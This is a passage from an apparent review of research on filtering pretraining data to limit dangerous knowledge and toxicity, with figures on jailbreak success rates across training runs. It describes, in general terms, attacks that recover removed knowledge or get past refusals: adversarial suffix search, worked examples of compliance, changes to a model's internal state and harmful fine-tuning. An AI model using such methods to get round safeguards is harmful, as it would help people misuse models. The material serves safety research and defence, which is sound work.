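The judge's errors make the exact rates doubtful. Two of the researchers labelled 400 replies by hand and agreed with only about half of the judge's non-refusal labels. Correcting for this lowers the average rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. A non-refusal may also be useless to an attacker, especially from such a small model, so the rates are better evidence of a model's propensity to comply than of its knowledge.

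The study is strong evidence that the training run affects which jailbreak prompts work, but weak evidence that the data recipe is the main influence on how often they work. In hand labels of 1,200 replies from four models, same-run pairs still agreed more than same-recipe pairs, by 0.156 compared with 0.203 under the original automatic judge. But with a different automatic judge, the recipe accounted for only 23% of the variance in average success rates, and the base model for 49%.

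### How many runs a comparison of datasets needs

Researchers who study filtering or rewriting harmful text often train one model on each dataset and compare the models' attack success rates. Chang and colleagues tested how often such a comparison would mislead. They took one model from each of two recipes and checked whether the pair ranked in the same order as the recipes' averages, each taken over six models. The pair ranked in the opposite order in 23.4% of comparisons. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because each six-model average includes the model being tested and is itself uncertain.

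The table shows how additional pretraining runs would make the dataset averages more precise. The standard error is the typical distance between a dataset's measured average and the average over a very large number of runs. The last column is the standard error times 2.77, the usual factor for comparing two averages with equal errors at 95% confidence. All figures are on the judge's uncorrected scale. The last row extends the researchers' formula beyond the designs they measured.

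| Pretraining runs per dataset | Standard error, in percentage points | Difference needed between two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

One run per dataset may therefore be enough to detect a large effect. When two recipes' averages were at least 8 points apart, comparing a single model from each gave the wrong order only 0.6% of the time. If a filter cut the attack success rate from 40% to 10%, variation between runs probably wouldn't explain the drop. If it cut the rate from 40% to 35%, researchers would need several runs on each dataset to know whether the filter had any effect.

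Repeating only the post-training takes much less compute than a new pretraining run (about 30 GPU-hours instead of about 745), but it is less useful. Four post-trained versions of one base model give a standard error of 2.9 points, because all four share the random variation from that base model's pretraining. Two base models with one post-trained version each give a standard error of 2.4 points. For the same reason, experiments that branch from a single partly trained model, such as the earlier experiment on the last part of pretraining, may underestimate how much the results would vary across complete runs.

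Studies of ordinary capabilities face the same problem. Gao and colleagues ran each pretraining experiment once because of the cost. To estimate the variation, they repeated the last 10% of one model's training on three different sets of text, and the average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But the three versions shared the first 90% of their training. When Magnusson and colleagues compared complete runs, the standard deviation for some recipes was as high as 2 points on most tasks.

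Repeated runs can confirm a small effect or cast doubt on it. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text with five runs each, and every run on one corpus scored higher than every run on the other. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), an extra stage of training improved models' recall of exact text in two of three runs but worsened it in the third, so a researcher who had done only the third run would have concluded that the extra stage hurts recall.

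### Whether larger models vary as much

Models in wide use are far larger than the ones in this study, and their runs may differ less from one another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel) measured how much predictions differed during pretraining between models trained with different seeds. The predictions moved apart partway through training and later became more alike again only in the larger models.

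If the same thing happens with refusals, separate runs of a large model might share more of their weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* gives some reason to expect this, since it found that jailbreaks transferred more often between models that represented harmless prompts similarly.

Chang and colleagues compared models of three sizes trained on one recipe and found no clear trend in the gap between same-run and same-recipe pairs. The gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These sizes are too small and too close together to show what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger. Larger tests soon require a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, using about 15,000 GPU-hours per run.

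## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge

The data recipes in Chang and colleagues' study were not designed to keep a dangerous subject out of a model. A developer who tries to do this assumes that a model cannot output facts it never learned, however someone words the request.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining are hard to preserve in such models. In the earlier work the paper reviews, further fine-tuning consistently undid these safeguards within several hundred steps (weight updates) or fewer.

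### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

The experiments concerned biology that might help someone make a weapon. The researchers measured knowledge of it indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions on advanced topics that are close to the dangerous ones but harmless in themselves.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A language model extracted the terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics, and 6,178 remained after checks. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus. This rule cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents with almost no computation. In the second stage, a small trained classifier scores the remaining documents and removes those above a threshold. Using both stages throughout added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

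By itself, the word list flagged 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled set, but 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. That percentage would be higher on ordinary web text, where relevant documents are much rarer. The classifier keeps many of the irrelevant documents from being removed, but it also lets through a few relevant ones that the word list had caught.

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mix that included scientific papers and instruction examples. The strong filter used only the word list and dropped every document the list flagged. The weak filter treated the web text the same way but also used the classifier on the final mix. The researchers repeated a little of the filtered data so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

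Multiple-choice tests can overestimate a model's knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. For 32% of the questions, three other language models all chose the correct answer after seeing only the answer options. The researchers dropped those questions from their main test. They also ran a second test that never shows the model the options together. The model reads the question, and the program selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

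| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed from the final mix | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Biology proxy, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology proxy, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because seeing the options lets a model rule some out without knowing the answer. A lack of practice with the format does not explain the lower scores, since extra training on multiple-choice questions improved both the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two percentage points.

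General ability hardly changed. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so the increase is probably not a real benefit of filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues released one model for each of the four combinations of filters they tried. A single pretraining run can mislead, but the four models' scores fell within narrow ranges (34.0% to 36.8% on multiple choice, and 24.4% to 26.8% with answers scored separately). Chance differences between runs are unlikely to have lowered all four by so much.

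A more serious reservation is that the filter suited the test unusually well. Its word list came from papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected, including some they had used to write the questions. A developer who has to guess which facts will matter to an attacker would probably do worse.

### Trying to get the knowledge back

The researchers next tried to draw out any remaining knowledge. They put 16 worked questions and answers at the start of the prompt, and they searched for a single adversarial suffix that would improve the model's answers across many questions. The filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered model when shown the worked examples.

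They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. The developer adds a small set of weights at several layers and trains them on both harmless and harmful text. The training aims to leave the model's internal state unchanged on harmless text. On harmful text, it aims to turn the internal state at right angles to its original direction, so that later layers can no longer use the information it carried. A stronger version also disturbs the internal state during training to push the model towards harmful output, and trains the model to resist.

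Neither circuit breaking nor filtering is clearly better against an attacker who can only write prompts. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and resisted worked examples better. Filtering did slightly better when the program scored each answer separately, and better on average against the suffix search.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on 24,453 papers about the topics the filter had targeted, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The longest comparable test they found in earlier work had 3,000 steps, and most had far fewer. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the circuit-broken ones. Even a short period of fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text made the circuit-broken models answer the biology questions again, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

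Circuit breaking blocks access to the facts but leaves them in the weights, so almost any change to the weights may restore access. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the facts from scratch, and Wikipedia articles on other subjects do not contain them.

The attack still took little compute, using less than 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, but they argue that the real obstacle is finding the right text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. That seems right for an amateur. A well-funded group with its own experts would have less trouble collecting the text, though it would also need the model less.

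One attack worked surprisingly well against filtering. An attacker with the weights can search directly for a change to the model's internal state that improves its answers, rather than for words that produce the change. This attack raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when each answer was scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted this attack and the worked examples better than models with either defense alone.

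Besides filtering the data, the researchers tried to teach the models false biology by adding incorrect papers to the final training mix. One version of the papers had subtle errors that a layperson would miss, and the other was filled with misplaced school-level cell biology. Neither clearly improved on filtering, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the papers taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better without giving them coherent false beliefs.

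### When the prompt supplies the facts

A model trained on filtered data can still read the missing information in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version, but in the open-book version it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

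The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Circuit-broken models did badly even when given the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstract, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model's search tool can find the material, the person using the model can find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for a single fact in a single abstract, but weaker for a model that can search for hours, collect scattered papers and work out how they fit together. A multiple-choice test on one abstract does not measure that ability.

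A developer that keeps its weights private could make use of the same gap by training one filtered model and connecting it to a restricted library only for approved users, such as vaccine researchers.

### Jailbreaks that work and yield nothing useful

O'Brien and colleagues did not train their 6.9-billion-parameter models to refuse requests, so there was no refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. They used prompts to try to extract facts from the models. Their results measure the models' knowledge but don't establish how an assistant trained on filtered data would respond to a jailbreak.

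A jailbreak fails if the assistant still refuses, and succeeds if the assistant tries to help, even if its answer is vague or wrong. The attacker gets nothing useful from a refusal or from a vague or wrong answer, but the assistant was willing to help only in the second case. The table gives an invented example in which two assistants each receive 100 harmful requests inside a jailbreak.

| Reply | Unfiltered assistant | Filtered assistant |
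|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 60 | 20 |
| Tries to help, but the answer is useless | 5 | 76 |
| Gives a useful answer | 35 | 4 |

If a judge counts every response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, filtering would appear to double the vulnerability, raising the success rate from 40% to 80%. If the judge also requires a useful answer, filtering would appear to nearly remove the vulnerability, lowering the rate from 35% to 4%. Both results would be correct because they use different definitions of success.

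When a request depends on rare technical facts, the stricter judge gives a better measure of the real danger. But the filtered assistant in this example is still easy to jailbreak, so filtering stops protecting against an attacker who finds the missing facts and pastes them into the prompt.

### Whether filtering also changes propensity

O'Brien and colleagues also tested two assistants with 1.7 billion parameters that Maini and colleagues had trained for a different purpose, one on ordinary data and one on data without toxic and harmful text. O'Brien's team attacked both with worked examples of compliance, suffix search, changes to the models' internal state and fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful exchanges. GPT-4o then graded replies to 250 further requests on whether the assistant refused, how correct the reply was and how specific it was. The final grade reflected both willingness and usefulness.

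The filtered assistant was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average, and substantially more vulnerable to worked examples. Suffix search and changes to the internal state had little effect on either assistant. Circuit breaking protected both. Training on replies that complied but gave subtly wrong instructions was largely ineffective. If it had worked, the resulting failures would have been harmless.

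Filtering protected models against hours of fine-tuning in one experiment but apparently made a model easier to jailbreak with a prompt in the other. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the effect depends on what the filter removes. Precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to attempt whatever the user asks, needs no precise facts and can emerge from many kinds of text. They think earlier suggestions that a model must understand bad behaviour to avoid it hold only for propensities.

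This hypothesis agrees with the theoretical expectation that filtering works best against harms that require specialized knowledge. It also fits a smaller experiment that O'Brien's team cites, in which Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 500 million parameters on another model's output instead of directly on web text. Those models also showed a durable lack of knowledge about a chosen subject.

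The evidence for the hypothesis is still indirect, because the two experiments differ in much more than the kind of text removed. One tested base models with multiple-choice biology questions, and the other measured compliance in much smaller assistants. The second had only one model for each dataset, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap. A cleaner test would filter both kinds of text out of the same corpus, separately and together, and measure knowledge and compliance in every model.

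Many abilities also fall between a fact and a propensity. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, takes some specialised knowledge, but a good programmer can work out much of it. The hypothesis makes no clear prediction for such skills, which are among those developers most want to limit.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

When only one paragraph of a document is a problem, filtering by whole documents either discards the harmless text too or lets the paragraph through. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from stray phrases in otherwise English documents.

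Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filter individual tokens. They tested two methods:

- **Loss masking** leaves the unwanted tokens in the text, so the model reads them, but the training procedure does not reward it for predicting them.
- **Removal** also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The first method keeps the surrounding text coherent, while the second prevents the model from learning from the token as context. With either, the model still trains normally on the rest of the document.

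Rathi and Radford's models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving biology and everything else. To label tokens, they used a tool that splits another model's internal state into many features, and selected about 600 related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens. The filter can therefore catch a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" as well as the noun. They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run on the whole corpus.

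At every filtering threshold, token filtering did less damage to the prediction of biology text than document filtering did, for the same loss of skill at predicting medical text. Rathi and Radford's largest model with token removal predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. Prediction improves slowly as computation grows, so these figures do not mean that the model knows 7,000 times less, but they do show a large gap between the two methods. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

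The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked about common health problems, the models with token filtering usually tried to answer, but their answers weren't useful. One began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and a judge rated the answers 10 to 20 times lower for correctness than those of the unfiltered model. Responses to ordinary instructions showed no major drop in quality.

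The proxy also makes a drawback of filtering easy to see, because someone who asked the filtered model about a symptom could get a confident but entirely false answer. A developer would want the model to say that it cannot help, so filtering still needs to be combined with refusal training.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it has barely seen. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer other requests, then tried new examples of both. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other requests. The model with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

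They suggest that refusal is easier to learn here because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, the result would not carry over to toxic language, since the words in an insult also appear throughout harmless text. The distinction is also coarse. Simple classifiers applied to the filtered models' internal states could separate medicine from everything else but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole subject, but might not be able to teach it to refuse one part and discuss another.

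This test used only plain questions, similar to those in the refusal training. Rathi and Radford did not put them inside a story or a role, or translate them into a rare language, so the result shows that refusal training works on a filtered model, but not whether the model would still refuse under a jailbreak.

Token filtering also made fine-tuning attacks require more data. The researchers compared it with RMU, an unlearning method that, like circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal state on unwanted text. They measured how much medical text each of the largest models had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. Token removal required 13 times as much text as RMU, loss masking 3 times as much, and document filtering only 1.5 times as much. The document filtering result is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two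 studies differ in subject, model sizes and measure of recovery.

The main practical weakness of filtering is that it depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then loses more of the knowledge it should keep, and the developer needs a larger model to make up for the loss.

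Documents that slip past a filter could do more harm at larger scale. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from only a few of them. Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments give this some support, since the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the corpus. If the same is true of learning facts, a larger corpus would need a more accurate filter. A filter that misses 2% of the relevant documents would leave 2,000 in a corpus that contained 100,000 of them, and 20,000 in a corpus ten times larger. Larger models did not show this problem in the token-filtering experiments, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

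### What developers of released models have reported

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report pretraining models from scratch at Anthropic with and without a filter that removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, science, code, mathematics or prose.

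Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over guessing, which scores 25%, shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so it is hard to tell how well the filter would work on a much more capable model. The result is for one of several filtering thresholds that the researchers tried. They left to later work the question of how much of the lost ability an attacker could recover with fine-tuning or information in the prompt.

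In the experiment, a classifier based on a large Claude model was the most accurate at separating harmful from harmless documents written by language models. But when the researchers added it as a second step in the filter, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real web pages. Developers therefore cannot judge a filter by its accuracy on such documents and have to test it by training a model on the filtered data.

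OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025. According to the model card, the company reused its GPT-4o filters, with a focus on hazardous biological knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study of how much harm someone could do with the larger model, adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, because a fact that appears in several papers will usually survive.

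Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published a clearer comparison for a much more capable model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's results on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

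Removing cyberattack material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

The likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found hacking ability had grown as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the growth to security content in general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks, which would have continued to teach much of the same skill.

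The timing of the filter could also explain the result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so its developers did not repeat pretraining. Later training could still build on whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The comparison therefore cannot show how much filtering the whole corpus would have achieved, and it is not a fair test of the hypothesis about precise knowledge.

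An outside test suggests that considerable ability remains. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

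Developers' reports usually omit the details others would need to learn from them. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several leading developers had published by 2025 and found that none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they checked that it worked. Moonshot has since published a before-and-after score, but Maier notes that its announcement omits any information about the training data or the amount of computation. Without knowing how much data Moonshot removed, readers can't tell whether 9.5 points is the most that filtering can reduce hacking ability or the result of removing only a little.

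The Anthropic and Moonshot comparisons also measure only what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. To learn whether filtering affects jailbreaks, a developer would have to give the filtered and unfiltered models the same refusal training, test them on the same jailbreak prompts, and count refusals separately from useful answers.

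## Experiments that remove toxic and harmful text

Developers filtered toxic language out of pretraining data years before they tried to filter out knowledge about weapons. Most still use simple filters that drop a small amount of text, such as pages from certain web addresses or with explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out pornographic and similar content and scrubbing personal data, and leaves tailored filters for individual harms to future models.

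Filtering toxic text out of the training data might make toxic output less likely, but it can't make it impossible. Filtering also removes examples that could help the model recognise toxic language, and post-training may depend on that ability.

### What toxicity filters cost

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. In one set of experiments, they scored every document in the web corpus C4 with the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then measured how much toxic text each model produced, how well it identified toxic text after fine-tuning for that task, and how well it answered questions on other subjects. The table gives the changes relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

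| Share of C4 removed | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 5% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 14% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 24% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 39% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Filtering reduced toxic continuations, but it had to be heavy, and it helped less when the prompt was already toxic. With the strictest filter, the rate of toxic continuations fell by about half for non-toxic prompts, from 41.8% to 19.8%, and by about a third for toxic prompts, from 84.6% to 55.0%. The mixture model predicts roughly this pattern, since a strongly toxic prompt can outweigh a low prior on toxic text.

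The losses look small in every row but the last, and some may be noise, since Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single identification test. The loss under the strictest filter is less likely to be noise. Nearly all of it came from two sets of deliberately difficult hate speech, where accuracy fell by 6.9 and 8.6 points, compared with less than 2 points on the other two tests. A heavily filtered model could apparently still learn to spot obvious abuse but was worse at spotting subtle abuse. The drop in question answering is less informative, because the filtered models also had less text to learn from.

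When the researchers instead removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, toxicity identification improved by 1.4% and toxic generation rose by 16%. They concluded that developers should use pretraining to teach a model to recognise toxic text, and rely on later methods to stop the model from generating it.

Filters for general quality can't replace toxicity filters. When Longpre and colleagues removed the pages that looked least like Wikipedia and books, their models produced 7% to 11% more toxic text. Books were among the highest-quality sources in their data and also the most toxic.

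### Which text the filters remove

Toxicity filters also remove harmless text, and more of it about some people than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over web samples that each contained about 128,000 mentions of named people. A word list that developers used to clean C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, compared with 3.0% and 1.6% for women and men with origins in formerly colonised countries. Some of this gap comes from text the filter was meant to catch, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions it removed was pornographic actor. Perspective removed only about 0.1% of mentions in every group.

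*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. One word list accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of racial and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones (3.5% compared with 5.7%). These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that filters over-flag marginalised groups in general.

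Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. This probably overstates the filters' error rate on ordinary text, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students also agreed only moderately with each other. Still, a word list that doesn't distinguish a sex education page from pornography will remove a lot of useful text.

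These errors are unfair to the people concerned, and they may also make filtering less effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 sentences in a corpus mention a minority group and 100 of them are hostile. A crude filter removes half of the hostile sentences and half of the harmless ones. That leaves 50 hostile sentences out of 500, which is still one in ten, so a model that learns what usually follows a mention of the group would learn the same association. To weaken the association, a filter has to remove hostile text at a higher rate than harmless text in the same context. An overall toxicity score for the corpus would not show whether the filter had done this.

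### The case for keeping toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the argument against filtering further by deliberately adding toxic text to the training data. They argue that a model that has seen more toxic language represents it more distinctly, so post-training can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities.

The argument starts from the idea that a model represents many concepts as directions in its internal state. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure how tangled a concept is by its largest overlap with any other:

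Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions for concepts i and j, each scaled to length one. The measure is 0 if a concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary overlap by 0.8, for example, then pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the medical direction. With an overlap of 0.2, this unwanted shift would be only 0.2 units.

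The researchers tested whether rare concepts are more entangled than common ones in a tiny transformer with a four-dimensional internal state. The transformer learned 12 repeating sequences, more than it had dimensions, so at least one pair of directions had to overlap by 0.43 or more. The researchers made some of the sequences rare and trained ten models on each mixture. As the rare sequences became more common, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

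*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides some independent support for this in full-sized language models. It found that models represent a factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, more linearly when the two names appear together more often in the pretraining data. But this result is a correlation, and it concerns factual relations rather than toxicity.

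For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the share of 4chan posts in the corpus from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models with different seeds at each level. General ability barely changed. With the total number of tokens held equal, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%.

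Li and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the output of each attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, and more heads had especially accurate probes. This shows that the model trained with 4chan text represented toxicity more clearly, but the representation was not necessarily less entangled, because a probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with those of other features. They did not report the entanglement measure for these larger models.

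### Whether toxic text makes a model easier to correct

The researchers tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

- **Prompting** put an instruction to be respectful before the text.
- **Steering** used the probes to find the 30 heads that best detected toxicity, then shifted their outputs away from the toxic direction while the model wrote.
- **Supervised fine-tuning and preference training** used general instruction and preference data.

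The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Toxigen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts is Gehman and colleagues' collection of sentence openings. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise in loss means the treatment made those predictions worse.

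| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
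| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

With no treatment, the toxic data made the model more toxic, as anyone would expect. After every treatment, the order reversed.

Preference training provides the best evidence for the claim. It hardly changed the clean model, but it cut the scores of the model trained with 4chan text by nearly half on Toxigen and by more than two thirds on Real Toxicity Prompts, at almost the same loss. The Toxigen score after preference training fell as the share of 4chan text grew, from 38.9 with none to 33.9 with 5%, 27.5 with 10% and 26.9 with 15%, before rising to 29.3 with 20%. Each level had only two seeds, but chance is unlikely to produce this trend.

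Supervised fine-tuning gave much weaker results. It removed the extra toxicity that the 4chan text had caused but left the two models less than three points apart on both tests. Such a small difference is odd if a clearer representation of toxicity helps post-training in general.

The same steering setting did more damage to the model trained on 4chan text, so comparing the two models at equal settings overstates that model's advantage. A fairer comparison matches them on loss, pairing strong steering of the clean model (2.88) with medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85). The 4chan model then does much better on Toxigen (8.2 compared with 19.8, where lower is better) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). Weak steering does very little damage to either model, and at that setting the 4chan model does better on both tests.

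The damage from steering is also a problem for the entanglement explanation. If the 4chan text had separated toxicity from other concepts, steering should have harmed the rest of the model less. Instead, strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model trained with toxic data and by 0.28 in the clean one. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same setting may steer one model more strongly than the other, but the loss figures don't support it.

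Another possible explanation is that all the toxic text came from one forum with a very recognisable style. In the mixture model, the 4chan posts could form their own component, and preference training could lower that whole component's weight at once. The clean model's remaining toxicity would be spread thinly through ordinary web text, with no single source to suppress. Researchers could test this by adding the same amount of toxic text from hundreds of different sites. If the benefit disappeared, it would have come from the separation between sources rather than the toxicity itself, and developers could not expect the same benefit from toxic text scattered through a normal corpus.

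Other work favours suppressing toxic text during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output, then reduces their influence on the model. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in untreated models, and up to three times less than with methods such as preference training. It doesn't directly test Li and colleagues' proposal to combine preference training with extra toxic data.

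Rathi and Radford succeeded in teaching refusal to models that had seen little medical text. They contrast this result with two earlier studies, by Longpre and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that filtering makes refusal harder to teach. One of those studies measured how well models classified toxic text and the other measured how toxic their continuations were, but neither measured refusal. A model could be poor at classifying subtle hate speech and still learn to decline requests for it. The closest evidence on compliance comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who found that an assistant trained without toxic and harmful text was more vulnerable to worked examples of compliance than its unfiltered counterpart.

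### The jailbreak test

Li and colleagues also ran an adversarial suffix search on 200 harmful requests.

| | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan text | 82% | 38.5% |

The results suggest that pretraining on toxic data can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. Without steering, however, the models trained with and without toxic data were about equally vulnerable, so the toxic data gave no protection by itself.

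With steering, the attack succeeded on 92 of 200 requests for the clean model and 77 of 200 for the model trained with toxic data. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still appear about 13% of the time (z = 1.5). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 points in favour of the clean model to 17 points in favour of the model trained with toxic data. The experiment would have needed about 680 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference.

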